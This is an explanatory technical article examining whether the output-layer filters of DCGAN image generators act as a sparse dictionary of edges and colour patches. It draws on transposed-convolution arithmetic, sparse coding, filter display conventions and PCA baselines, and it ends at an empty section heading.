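# Reading the output filters of GAN generators as a dictionary of edges and colours

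## How a generator's last layer makes an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other so that one of them, the generator, learns to produce images resembling a given collection of photographs. The last layer of a convolutional generator makes an image by adding up many copies of a few dozen small colour patterns, each copy with its own position and strength. These patterns, called output filters, are learned weights that can be displayed as tiny pictures, and many look like edges and patches of colour. Several researchers have concluded that the generator builds images from a dictionary, a fixed set of patterns whose weighted sums make up the images, as in the older technique of sparse coding. Most of the direct evidence on this interpretation dates from 2014 to 2021 and comes from small networks.

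### The two networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the scheme. The generator $G$ takes a vector $z$ of random numbers and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The other network, the discriminator $D$, takes an image and outputs a probability that it came from the real photographs. Both networks train on one quantity, in opposite directions:

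$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_z\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a real image, and the two $\mathbb{E}$s are averages over real images and over random vectors. Training alternates between adjusting $D$ to raise this quantity and adjusting $G$ to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In theory, training ends when generated images have the same distribution as real ones and $D$ outputs 0.5 for every image, but Inkawhich (2018) warns in *DCGAN Tutorial* that models do not always reach this point in practice.

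The generator's weights therefore get their training signal only through the discriminator. No term in the formula rewards edge-like filters or the use of only a few filters at a time, so if a trained generator has either property, it is a by-product of training.

### From a random vector to 64 feature maps

Early GANs built from convolutional networks were unstable to train. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) found a family of designs that trained reliably on several datasets, and named it DCGAN. Its generator is small enough to follow from end to end. The sizes below come from Inkawhich's version, which makes 64 × 64 pixel images of faces.

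| Step | Result (channels × height × width) | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 100 × 1 × 1 | |
| Layer 1 | 512 × 4 × 4 | batch normalisation, ReLU |
| Layer 2 | 256 × 8 × 8 | batch normalisation, ReLU |
| Layer 3 | 128 × 16 × 16 | batch normalisation, ReLU |
| Layer 4 | 64 × 32 × 32 | batch normalisation, ReLU |
| Layer 5 (output layer) | 3 × 64 × 64 | tanh |

Each result is a stack of grids, one for each channel. Each grid is called a feature map, and its numbers, called activations, give the channel's strength at each position. Further down the table, the grids become larger and fewer, until only three remain, which are the red, green and blue of the picture.

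For each channel, batch normalisation subtracts the mean over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Radford and colleagues found it critical for getting deep generators to learn at all; without it, a generator could collapse to the same image for every random vector. After batch normalisation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative number with zero.

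Together, these two operations determine how often a channel is exactly zero. Inkawhich's code starts every shift at 0, so a channel whose values spread evenly around their mean begins training with about half of its activations at zero. Training can then lower the shift, which sets more of them to zero, or raise it, which sets fewer. Activations are sparse when only a small share of the channels is non-zero at a given position, so having half of them at zero is far from sparse.

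The output layer turns the 64 feature maps into the image. Its filters contain 3,072 weights, less than a thousandth of the roughly 3.6 million in the whole generator. The other weights determine where the filters appear in the image and how strongly.

### Stamping and adding

All five layers are transposed convolutions. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this operation as a kind of broadcasting, in which each input number multiplies a small grid of weights, called the kernel, and the resulting grids are placed on the output, where overlapping values add up. The stride is how far apart the grids from neighbouring inputs are placed.

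A one-dimensional case shows everything that matters. Take two activations, 3 and 1, a kernel of (1, 2, 1), and a stride of 2.

| Place on the canvas | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp from the 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | | |
| Stamp from the 1 | | | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The stamps overlap at the third place. Neither stamp contains the 4 that appears there, and nobody could tell from that number alone how much each stamp contributed.

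Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, explain the name "transposed convolution" by writing convolutions as matrices. In the example, the matrix has two columns, (1, 2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 2, 1), which are the kernel in its two possible positions. Multiplying the first column by 3 and the second by 1, then adding them, gives the output (3, 6, 4, 2, 1). An ordinary convolution with the same kernel and stride multiplies by the transpose of this matrix, which turns five numbers into two. Applying it to the output does not recover the original activations, since it gives 19 and 9 instead of 3 and 1. Dumoulin and Visin therefore advise against the common name "deconvolution", which properly means the inverse of a convolution.

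Dosovitskiy, Springenberg and colleagues (2014) use yet another name, "up-convolution", in *Learning to Generate Chairs, Tables and Cars with Convolutional Networks*. They describe the operation as inserting zeros between the activations and then convolving, which gives the same result. Convolving (3, 0, 1) with the kernel (1, 2, 1) again gives 3, 6, 4, 2, 1. This type of output layer is not peculiar to GANs. Their networks had no discriminator and learned to reproduce rendered pictures of furniture and cars from a description of the object and the viewpoint, by minimising squared error.

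In two dimensions, with colour and many channels, the output layer computes

$$y[p] = b + \sum_{r} \sum_{q} S_r[q]\; W_r[p - s\,q]$$

- $p$ is a pixel, given by its row and column, and $y[p]$ is its value before the tanh: three numbers, for red, green and blue.
- $b$ is the bias, a constant for each of the three colours. Inkawhich's generator leaves it out, so there $b = 0$.
- $r$ runs over the incoming channels, 64 of them in this network.
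- $S_r$ is the feature map of channel $r$, and $S_r[q]$ is its activation at position $q$ of the 32 × 32 grid.
- $s$ is the stride, here 2.
- $W_r$ is the output filter of channel $r$, a pattern of 4 × 4 pixels in three colours. $W_r[p - s\,q]$ is the part of it that lands on pixel $p$ when the stamp sits at $q$, and it is zero when the stamp does not reach that far.

Thirty-two copies of a filter in a row, each 4 pixels wide and starting 2 pixels after the previous one, cover 66 pixels. The layer trims one pixel from each end, which leaves 64. Because the filter is twice as wide as the stride, two grid positions along each axis, or four in total, contribute to each pixel away from the border. Each position has 64 channels, so each colour value in those pixels is a sum of 256 products of an activation and a filter weight.

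The formula contains only multiplication by fixed weights and addition, so each of the 64 channels' contributions to a given image can be computed separately, and these partial pictures add up to exactly $y$. Earlier layers can't be split into separate pixel contributions this way because there is a ReLU between them and the image. Much of the appeal of looking at output filters comes from this exact decomposition.

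The final tanh squeezes every number into the range between −1 and 1, to which Radford and colleagues had also scaled their training images. They left batch normalisation out of the output layer because normalising every layer made training unstable, and they found that a bounded output helped the model cover the colours of the training images sooner. The tanh changes numbers near zero only a little, but it flattens further out. A stamp that adds 1 to a sum of 0 raises the pixel by 0.76, whereas the same stamp added to a sum of 2 raises it by only 0.03. The same pattern at the same strength can therefore be obvious in a mid-grey region and almost invisible in a bright one.

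### Two ways to slice the weights

The output layer's 3,072 weights form a 64 × 3 × 4 × 4 array. The dimensions are, in order, incoming channel, outgoing channel, height and width, according to the documentation for *ConvTranspose2d*, the PyTorch component that Inkawhich uses for the layer.

For each of the 64 incoming feature maps, the layer's weights contain a 3 × 4 × 4 slice, which is a colour picture of 4 × 4 pixels. The layer outputs this picture when that feature map has a single activation of 1 and everything else is zero. The edge-and-colour reading applies to these 64 slices, called the output filters $W_r$.

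Fixing the outgoing channel leaves three pieces of 64 × 4 × 4, for red, green and blue. The red piece holds the weights used to compute the red value of any pixel from the feature maps. It has 64 numbers at each point, so it can't be viewed directly as an image. The ambiguity can cause confusion because people usually count one filter per outgoing channel in an ordinary convolution. By that convention, a DCGAN's output layer has three filters, which are unsuitable for displaying to look for edges.

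### Sparse coding

The idea of composing images from a dictionary is about two decades older than GANs and comes from neuroscience. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why certain cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to small, oriented pieces of structure. They assumed that a patch of an image, $I$, is a weighted sum of patterns:

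$$I(x,y) = \sum_i a_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

The patterns $\phi_i$ are the same for all images. Together they form the dictionary, and later writers call each one an atom. The coefficients $a_i$ change from patch to patch. Olshausen and Field conjectured that any natural image needs only a few descriptors out of a large set, and so they looked for patterns and coefficients that minimise

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i g\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

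The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes activity, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\sigma$ is a constant that fixes the scale. For $g$ they tried the absolute value and two other functions, with similar results. All three give a smaller penalty when activity is concentrated in a few coefficients than when it is spread over many. With the absolute value and $\sigma = 1$, two coefficients of 1 have a penalty of 2, while a single coefficient of 1.41, which has the same sum of squares, has a penalty of 1.41.

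The procedure alternates between searching for the best coefficients for each patch, with the patterns fixed, and shifting the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. Olshausen and Field ran it on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, which they had filtered to even out coarse and fine detail. They started from 192 random patterns and presented about 400,000 patches. Nearly all the resulting patterns were localised to a small part of the patch and had a definite orientation and scale. They look like short strokes and edges. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, liken them to Gabor wavelets, which are stripes that fade out away from a centre.

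Two comparisons in the 1996 paper give the result some support. Principal components analysis also writes patches as weighted sums, but it requires the coefficients to be uncorrelated rather than sparse, and it produced patterns that extend across the whole patch. Olshausen and Field also tested their algorithm on artificial images they had composed from a few known parts (single pixels, gratings or Gabor functions), and it recovered those parts.

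That dictionary had 192 atoms, fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) studied the case where the atoms outnumber the effective dimensions of the input. A patch then has many possible decompositions, and the penalty on activity selects one that uses only the atoms needed to represent the patch.

### The convolutional version

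Classical sparse coding cuts an image into patches and, as *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2014) points out, reconstructs each in isolation. The same edge at two places within a patch needs two atoms. Convolutional sparse coding works on the whole image at once and lets every atom appear at any position, with overlaps, so each atom has a map of coefficients. In *WARP-LCA*, Kasenbacher, Ehret and colleagues (2024) write the image as $x = \Phi \circledast a$, where $\Phi$ is a set of small colour kernels, $a$ is a stack of coefficient maps, one per kernel, and $\circledast$ is a transposed convolution with a stride. With $W$ in place of $\Phi$ and $S$ in place of $a$, this is the formula of the output layer without the bias.

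Ganz and Elad (2021) base their account of generators in *Improved Image Generation via Sparsity* on this match. All layers but the last turn the random vector into coefficients, and the last layer multiplies these by a convolutional dictionary. They call this last step "exactly the CSC synthesis process", where CSC stands for convolutional sparse coding. The arithmetic is the same except for the tanh. In Inkawhich's generator, the dictionary would also be heavily overcomplete, because each grid position has 64 activations but, with a stride of 2, accounts for only four pixels, or 12 colour values.

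The match covers only how coefficients become an image, because the two methods obtain their coefficients differently. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke, 2026) starts from an existing image and runs 1,000 steps of a search for coefficients that reproduce it while keeping the sum of their absolute values low. A generator instead computes its activations from a random vector in a single pass, and its training objective does not penalise using many of them. Ganz and Elad acknowledge part of this difference, noting that sparse coding begins from a sparse vector and a GAN from a dense random one.

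The coefficients in the search by Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke can be negative, so one atom can draw an edge with its dark side on the left or on the right. Activations can't be negative after a ReLU, so a DCGAN that needs both edges has to learn a filter for each or combine other filters to make the missing one.

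## What was seen in the filters, and what was concluded

Drawing an output filter requires only the weights of the output layer, not a generated image. The weights have to be converted to colours, and the conversion rule has a large effect on how the filter looks, including whether it looks like an edge.

### From weights to a grid of pictures

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Take the weights of one output filter.
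2. Convert the weights, which are small positive and negative numbers, to the range from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).
3. Enlarge each pixel to a visible square.
4. Do the same for every filter and lay the results out in rows.

Step 2 leaves the most room for choice. One rule scales each filter separately, so that its lowest weight becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Another uses one scale for all filters, $v = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{w}{2m}$, where $w$ is a weight, $v$ is the displayed value and $m$ is the largest absolute weight in the layer, so a weight of zero appears as mid-grey. Here are both rules applied to three invented filters, each reduced to a row of four pixels in one colour, with $m = 0.2$.

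| Filter | Weights | Own scale | Common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| B | −0.002, −0.002, 0.002, 0.002 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.505, 0.505 |
| C | 0.10, 0.10, 0.12, 0.12 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.80, 0.80 |

Shown on its own scale, each filter looks like the same sharp edge, black on the left and white on the right. On the common scale, only A still looks like that. B is a hundred times weaker than A, so its two halves are almost the same grey. C brightens all four pixels, so it is basically a light patch with a small step in the middle.

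Giving each filter its own scale hides both its strength and its mean. The mean matters for the "colour" half of the edge-and-colour reading, because a filter that lays down an even orange has a large mean and hardly any variation. Subtracting the mean of each colour before scaling removes the orange, and stretching the remainder to full contrast displays the slight unevenness that is left. The same layer can therefore look like mostly colours or mostly edges, depending on whether the mean is subtracted. Scaling red, green and blue separately also hides hue. For example, a filter with a strong step in red, and steps a twentieth as large in green and blue, appears as a black-and-white edge.

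Showing the filters on a common scale can also mislead, because the output layer multiplies weights by activations, and nothing fixes the size of either one alone. If B's weights are a hundredth the size of A's but its activations are a hundred times as large, the two filters produce equally strong edges. Batch normalisation makes this possible, because its learned scale and shift can multiply all of a channel's activations by a hundred. A filter that looks faint in the grid may therefore still be important, and checking this requires looking at the activations.

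The signs of a filter's weights also matter. In a DCGAN, activations can't be negative, so the network always adds the filter's pattern with those signs. A filter with weights −0.12, −0.12, −0.10, −0.10 darkens every pixel it touches, but scaled to its own range it would look like a fourth copy of the edge in the table. *Detecting GAN-generated Imagery using Color Cues* (2018) describes a representative later design that uses leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of removing them. In such a network, a filter can also appear in the image as its negative, with light and dark exchanged and each colour replaced by its opposite.

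The last layer in that design is a 1 × 1 convolution, so each output filter consists of three numbers, which make a single colour. A grid of these filters would show no edges, however many the generated images contain, because all the spatial structure would come from the arrangement of the activations. The edge-and-colour reading applies only to generators whose output filters cover several pixels. A 4 × 4 filter has room for an edge or a blob but hardly for a curve or a texture. If the software enlarges it with smooth interpolation instead of plain squares, its four rows of pixels can look like a convincing soft-edged stroke.

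Instead of reading the weights directly, *Learning Multiscale Convolutional Dictionaries for Image Reconstruction* (2020) feeds a decoder a code with a single active entry and subtracts the output for a code of all zeros. This removes whatever the biases and batch normalisation contribute regardless of the code. For an output layer without its tanh, the result is exactly the filter $W_r$. The method also works on a stack of layers with non-linear steps between them, where no single set of weights could be displayed. Applied to the decoder of a U-Net, a common network for turning images into other images, it produced patterns that looked much less like curvelets (a classical set of oriented, elongated strokes) than those of the paper's own linear dictionary. The U-Net patterns come from many layers at once, so they don't contradict anything seen in output filters, but they do suggest that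 activating one unit doesn't produce neat oriented strokes in every image-making network.

### The published pictures

Dosovitskiy and colleagues displayed output filters before DCGANs existed. They used a version of their chair generator with two separate streams, one for the colour image and one for a mask that marks which pixels belong to the chair, and showed the filters of both. They write only that, "as to be expected, they include edges and blobs". A few filters look nearly empty but turned out to have a function. Their appearance suggests that the display did not stretch each filter to full contrast. The network had no discriminator, so adversarial training is not necessary to produce edge-like output filters.

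They thought that activating one unit at a time, which for the last feature maps amounts to displaying the output filters, gives a rough idea of the representation but does not show how the network functions, which "involves a clever combination of many neurons". Their results from earlier layers support this caution. Single units one layer further back still produced edge-like images, but single units in the layers before that produced only blurry clouds, although the finished chairs were sharp. To find the source of the sharpness, they took the 8 × 8 grid of activations for one chair and kept only a central region, which they enlarged from 2 × 2 to the full grid. The chair was sharp in the middle of the region, where many neighbouring units were active, and blurry towards the border. The fine detail came from combinations of neighbouring units, so it did not appear in pictures of single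 units.

None of the figures in the DCGAN paper shows the generator's output filters. Radford and colleagues list visualising the filters GANs learn among their contributions, but the pictures are of the discriminator. They used guided backpropagation, which traces a unit's response back to the pixels responsible for it, to display six features from the discriminator's last convolutional layer. Several responded to beds, the main object in the training photographs. In an earlier layer of the generator, they removed about 200 feature maps associated with windows and looked at how the generated bedrooms changed.

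Ganz and Elad show the output atoms of a DCGAN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs of animals and vehicles. The output layer has 128 atoms of 4 × 4 pixels in three colours. A second grid shows 128 composite atoms of 8 × 8 pixels, each made by combining small atoms at 3 × 3 neighbouring positions using the weights of the layer before. The composite atoms are 8 pixels wide because the stride is 2, so three 4-pixel patterns in a row cover 8 pixels. Ganz and Elad comment that the composite atoms are more complex than the small ones, as they expected.

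These two grids are weaker evidence about GANs in general than they may appear. Ganz and Elad show them to demonstrate the atoms' variety and richness, as is customary in sparse coding, and do not use them to test anything. The atoms also come from a network with an added constraint that forces its activations to be sparse. Ganz and Elad added it after finding that ordinary training did not make the activations sparse enough for their interpretation. The composite atoms are also idealised, because they are products of two layers' weights. A standard DCGAN has batch normalisation and a ReLU between those layers, so the product shows only what the layers would produce if the ReLU let every value through.

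The figure most closely tied to the edge-and-colour reading is in *Forward Super-Resolution* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2021), a theoretical paper that tries to explain why GANs can learn realistic images even though the general problem is intractable in the worst case. Allen-Zhu and Li show 64 output filters, each 6 × 6 pixels in three colours, from a DCGAN trained on photographs of churches, and call them "edge-color features". They trained this network with multi-scale gradients, so the generator outputs an image at several resolutions and the discriminator evaluates all of them. Intermediate layers therefore have their own output layers and learn to produce small versions of the image, which they would not do in an ordinary DCGAN.

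More recent work of this kind is scarce. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, trained a six-layer DCGAN on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and measured what each filter contributes to every pixel of 32 generated faces. They switched off many combinations of filters and averaged the change in the image when the filter being measured was added back. This average estimates the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They found that filters in the early layers contributed to high-level facial features and filters in the later layers to edges and textures. The supporting figure shows three selected filters per layer, with the contributions normalised for visibility, so the same questions about contrast apply to it as to a grid of weights.

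Dixit and colleagues count filters by outgoing channel, so their last layer has only three, and removing one removes a whole colour from the picture. Output filters as defined here correspond to the filters they count in the layer before, where each unit produces one feature map and the last layer stamps that map's pattern across the face. The network's total of 1,987 filters fits layers of 1,024, 512, 256, 128, 64 and 3, which would mean 64 such patterns. The method shows a filter's contribution to whole faces but doesn't show the small pattern itself.

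### From edge-colour features to a sparse basis

*Forward Super-Resolution* draws a conclusion that goes well beyond the filters' appearance. It claims that the edge-colour features form a "(nearly orthogonal) basis" for images, with "very sparse" coefficients. Two filters are orthogonal when the products of their corresponding weights add up to zero, so that neither contains any of the other. In a basis, every image has exactly one decomposition.

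A Microsoft Research post about the paper explains that the hidden layers produce the numbers that determine which edge-colour features the generator uses to paint each part of the image. For a patch on the boundary of an object, the generator can select an edge feature, and all the other features are unlikely to appear there. For a patch inside an object, it can select a colour feature instead. The post uses this to explain the sharp boundaries and even surfaces of real photographs.

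The theory models photographs as the output of an imaginary "target generator" whose activations are assumed to be sparse. The network in training has to learn to imitate this generator. Whether a trained DCGAN selects one or two features per patch is a separate question. Allen-Zhu and Li did measure activations in trained generators, but those measurements are distinct from the grid of filters.

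The paper cites earlier work by the same two authors, *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020), for the claim about a nearly orthogonal basis with very sparse coefficients. The experiments in *Feature Purification* are on image classifiers. The word "adversarial" appears throughout, but its meaning differs from the one in GANs. Adversarial training there means training a classifier on images altered slightly to fool it, and involves no generator.

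Several of its findings resemble the claims about GANs. Allen-Zhu and Li took the first-layer filters of AlexNet, an early image classifier, after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and reconstructed images as weighted sums of those filters. On average, at most 4.05% of the coefficients were non-zero. They also compared filters with each other, in AlexNet and in a deeper classifier called ResNet-34, using

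$$\theta(w, w') = \frac{|\langle w, w' \rangle|}{\|w\|\,\|w'\|}$$

Here $\langle w, w' \rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding weights, and $\|w\|$ is the square root of the sum of a filter's squared weights. The measure is 0 for orthogonal filters and 1 for filters that differ only in strength or sign. It was small for most pairs, and the paper gives 0.2 as an example of a small value.

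This is decent evidence that natural images have sparse decompositions into filters that a classifier can learn, but poor evidence about generators. A classifier's first layer compares its filters with an existing image, while a generator's output layer adds its filters up to make one. The sparse reconstructions also used filters from adversarial training, and according to the same paper, ordinary training leaves a small mixture of many other patterns in each filter. Near-orthogonality is an assumption in the paper's mathematics. For simplicity, its model uses a dictionary with exactly as many atoms as the data have dimensions, all of them orthogonal. Allen-Zhu and Li also say that their main point is not to show that neural networks can do sparse coding.

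Orthogonality is at least easy to check for a generator, since it depends only on the weights. A 6 × 6 filter in three colours has 108 numbers, so 64 such filters could all be mutually orthogonal. Ganz and Elad's 128 atoms could not, because each has only 48 numbers, which allows at most 48 mutually orthogonal patterns. Low values of $\theta$, however, need to be compared with those of random filters. In a grid of pure noise, where each filter is 108 independent random numbers with mean zero, about 96% of pairs would have $\theta$ below 0.2.

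Similarity between filters has to be calculated rather than judged from the grid. Filter C from the table has weights 0.10, 0.10, 0.12, 0.12, and its mirror image has weights 0.12, 0.12, 0.10, 0.10. When each is drawn on its own scale, they look like opposite edges, one dark on the left and the other dark on the right. But their $\theta$ is 0.98, so they are almost the same filter.

### The premises of the dictionary reading

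Concluding from a grid of small pictures that the filters form a dictionary requires seven claims, most of which could be true or false independently. A picture of one network's weights can establish only the first.

1. *The output filters look like edges and patches of colour.* A grid can support this if its maker states the scaling rule and a viewer can tell a strong edge from a faint or lopsided one. The published wording is loose. That a set of filters "includes" edges and blobs is compatible with many of them being neither.

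2. *The look is informative*, in the sense that the network has these filters because of how photographs are structured. Judging this requires a comparison, for example with the filters of an untrained network or of one trained on images without edges. Radford and colleagues put randomly initialised features beside their pictures of the discriminator for this reason.

3. *The same patterns serve as detectors.* The Microsoft Research post includes this claim: the theory needs the discriminator's first layer to use approximately the same edge-colour features as the generator's output layer. Two grids side by side can show a resemblance. They can't show that the discriminator's response to a pattern measures how much of it the generator used.

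4. *Few filters are active at any one position.* A picture of weights contains no information about activations. A generator could have 64 perfect edges and add up all 64 of them everywhere.

5. *The set is unique.* The grid displays the filters that training arrived at, and any other set that would make the same images is invisible. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem recovers the filters up to their order, but it assumes sparse coefficients and nearly orthogonal filters, so this use of it depends on the previous premise.

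6. *Each filter does in the image what its picture suggests.* For a single stamp on an empty canvas this is true by arithmetic, apart from the tanh. In a generated image, however, many stamps overlap at every pixel, and the picture shows a filter without any of the others. This is the point of Dosovitskiy and colleagues' warning.

7. *Other networks have the same filters.* For networks that learn the same images with the same design, this would follow if the set were unique. Otherwise it requires separately trained networks whose filters someone can match one by one. The existing grids are no help, since they come from chairs, churches and CIFAR-10, with different training methods and, in the two GANs, different filter sizes.

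## Why edges and colours appear, and how much their appearance proves

Edge-like output filters are informative only if a network that had learned less would have different ones. A useful baseline is a network that has learned only that nearby pixels in photographs tend to have similar values. Four pixels are enough to work out what its filters would look like.

### Edges from correlations alone

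Take a grey patch of 2 × 2 pixels, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over many photographs. Let $a$ be the correlation between two pixels that share a side, and $b$ the correlation across the diagonal. With the pixels in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, the correlation matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & a & a & b \\ a & 1 & b & a \\ a & b & 1 & a \\ b & a & a & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

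Principal components analysis (PCA) finds the patterns along which patches vary most. These are the eigenvectors of $C$, the patterns that $C$ rescales without changing their shape. The scale factor, or eigenvalue, is the variance of the patches along that pattern. For example, the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) is an edge, bright on the left and dark on the right. Multiplying it by the first row of $C$ gives $1 - a + a - b = 1 - b$, and the other rows give the same number with matching signs, so the edge is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $1 - b$. The other three patterns work out the same way. The last two columns use $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.85$.

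| Pattern | Top row, bottom row | Eigenvalue | Value | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat patch | + +, + + | $1 + 2a + b$ | 3.65 | 91.25% |
| Vertical edge | + −, + − | $1 - b$ | 0.15 | 3.75% |
| Horizontal edge | + +, − − | $1 - b$ | 0.15 | 3.75% |
| Checkerboard | + −, − + | $1 - 2a + b$ | 0.05 | 1.25% |

The four patterns are the same for all values of $a$ and $b$, which affect only their ranking. Edges rank above the checkerboard whenever $a$ is greater than $b$, meaning adjacent pixels are more alike than diagonal ones. Blurred television static meets this condition even though it contains no edges. Because the two edges have equal eigenvalues, any mixture of them is an equally good principal component. Adding them gives a diagonal edge, bright in one corner and dark in the opposite one. Edge shapes at every angle therefore follow from second-order statistics (the variances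 of pixels and the correlations between pairs of them), without sparse coding.

An output layer doesn't compute principal components, so the link to its filters needs one more step. Ignore the overlap between stamps and the tanh, and suppose that the activations are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The generated patches then have the correlations in $C$ exactly when

$$\sum_r W_r W_r^\top = C, \qquad\text{which implies}\qquad \sum_r (W_r \cdot u_i)^2 = \lambda_i$$

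where each filter $W_r$ is a column of four numbers, $u_i$ is one of the four patterns scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_i$ is its eigenvalue. Many sets of filters satisfy the first equation, but by the second they all contain the same total amount of each pattern. About 91% of the squared weight is flat, 7.5% is edges and 1.25% is checkerboard. If the person drawing the grid subtracts each filter's mean, the flat part disappears and edges make up 86% of what is left. For purely random weights the figure is 67%, because two of the three remaining patterns are edges.

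A four-pixel filter has room for little besides edges, so larger filters are a fairer test. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) shows sets of 7 × 7 patterns that reproduce the correlations of natural photographs but are otherwise random mixtures. It reports no regular structure in them except that they are band-passed, meaning that they contain detail that is neither very fine nor very coarse. A grid of clean edges at that size would therefore need some explanation beyond correlations. Output filters of 4 × 4 and 6 × 6 pixels fall between these two cases.

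### Colour

In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel are also strongly correlated, since a brighter light raises all three. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair has a correlation of 0.9. The principal components are then brightness (all three values together), with eigenvalue $1 + 2 \times 0.9 = 2.8$, and two colour differences, each with eigenvalue $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. A colour difference raises one colour while lowering another, so it is a contrast between opposite hues.

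If the correlations in space and in colour simply multiply, the eigenvalues do too. A 2 × 2 colour patch has 12 components:

| Pattern | How many | Eigenvalue of each |
|---|---|---|
| Flat patch in brightness | 1 | 10.22 |
| Edge in brightness | 2 | 0.42 |
| Flat patch in a colour difference | 2 | 0.365 |
| Checkerboard in brightness | 1 | 0.14 |
| Edge in a colour difference | 4 | 0.015 |
| Checkerboard in a colour difference | 2 | 0.005 |

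The first five components are a grey patch, two black-and-white edges and two patches of colour. They form a small dictionary of edges and colours that comes from two kinds of correlation. Coloured edges rank far lower. With other numbers, the colour patches could rank above the black-and-white edges, but both would stay well above coloured edges as long as the correlations are high.

In real photographs, the three pairs of colour channels are unequally correlated, which breaks the tie between the two colour differences. Eichhorn and colleagues recount Buchsbaum and Gottschalk's classic result that decorrelating the signals of the eye's three types of colour receptor produces a brightness channel, a red–green channel and a blue–yellow channel.

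*A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) applies PCA to 3.1 million patches of 11 × 11 pixels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compares the top 15 components with the 96 first-layer filters of the classifier AlexNet. The colour filters largely follow the two colour directions found among the top components. The comparison is by eye, and the display rescales each filter's colours to emphasise them, but the published grids of output filters have no comparison of this kind.

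### What sparse coding and ICA add

A photograph's statistics are roughly the same everywhere in the frame, so the principal components of larger patches are waves that span the whole patch. Olshausen and Field's strokes are localised, and finding them requires information that correlations between pixels don't contain.

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses that information. It first whitens the patches, rescaling them so that all correlations vanish and every pattern has the same variance. It then searches for patterns whose responses are as far from Gaussian as possible. One measure of this distance is excess kurtosis, $\mathbb{E}[s^4] - 3$ for a response $s$ with mean 0 and variance 1. A Gaussian response scores 0. A response that is zero nine times out of ten, and otherwise $+\sqrt{10}$ or $-\sqrt{10}$, has the same variance and scores 7. On photographs, high kurtosis and sparseness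 largely go together, which explains why ICA and sparse coding find similar patterns.

Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, ran PCA and ICA on 64 × 64 patches from ImageNet. PCA gave extended waves, while ICA gave localised, oriented patterns like AlexNet's first-layer filters. They also tracked three classifiers during training and found that the excess kurtosis of the first layer's responses rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. AlexNet's Gabor-like filters formed during the same period, so their appearance does indicate that the network has learned more than correlations.

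A controlled experiment by Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, supports this. They trained a small fully connected network to distinguish two kinds of artificial 28 × 28 image, one varying more rapidly across space than the other. The images had sharp edges, and about half of the 100 hidden units developed localised weights. When they replaced the images with Gaussian noise that had the same correlations, the network was only slightly less accurate, but all its units had wave-like weights spread over the whole image. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) reports the same contrast for networks whose smallest weights are removed over repeated rounds of training. Localised weights did not emerge when these networks were trained on a Gaussian copy of small ImageNet pictures.

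Localised filters are not proof of sparse coding. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) derives how a single non-linear unit learns and shows that localised weights emerge from the higher-order statistics of the input (those involving more than two pixels at once), even though the objective has no term rewarding sparseness or efficiency.

Even this partial evidence is mostly unavailable in a DCGAN's output layer, because the filters are too small. Ingrosso and Goldt measured localisation with the inverse participation ratio, which is $\sum_i w_i^4 / (\sum_i w_i^2)^2$ for a filter with weights $w_i$. It is 1 for a single non-zero weight and $1/D$ for $D$ weights of equal magnitude. In a 28 × 28 image, an even-contrast edge that fills a 4 × 4 square scores 0.0625, while a wave across the whole image scores about 0.002, so the two are easy to tell apart. The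 same edge also scores 0.0625 in a 4 × 4 filter, but that is the lowest score possible for a filter of that size. Every pattern in the filter is localised because the filter is only four pixels wide. A wave with half a cycle across those four pixels changes from bright to dark once and looks like a soft edge.

A filter this small can still have an orientation, but the 2 × 2 case shows that correlations are enough to produce one. The 6 × 6 filters that Allen-Zhu and Li displayed have a little more room. A 4 × 4 edge inside one of them scores 0.0625, compared with a minimum of 0.028.

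### How a GAN learns the statistics of patches

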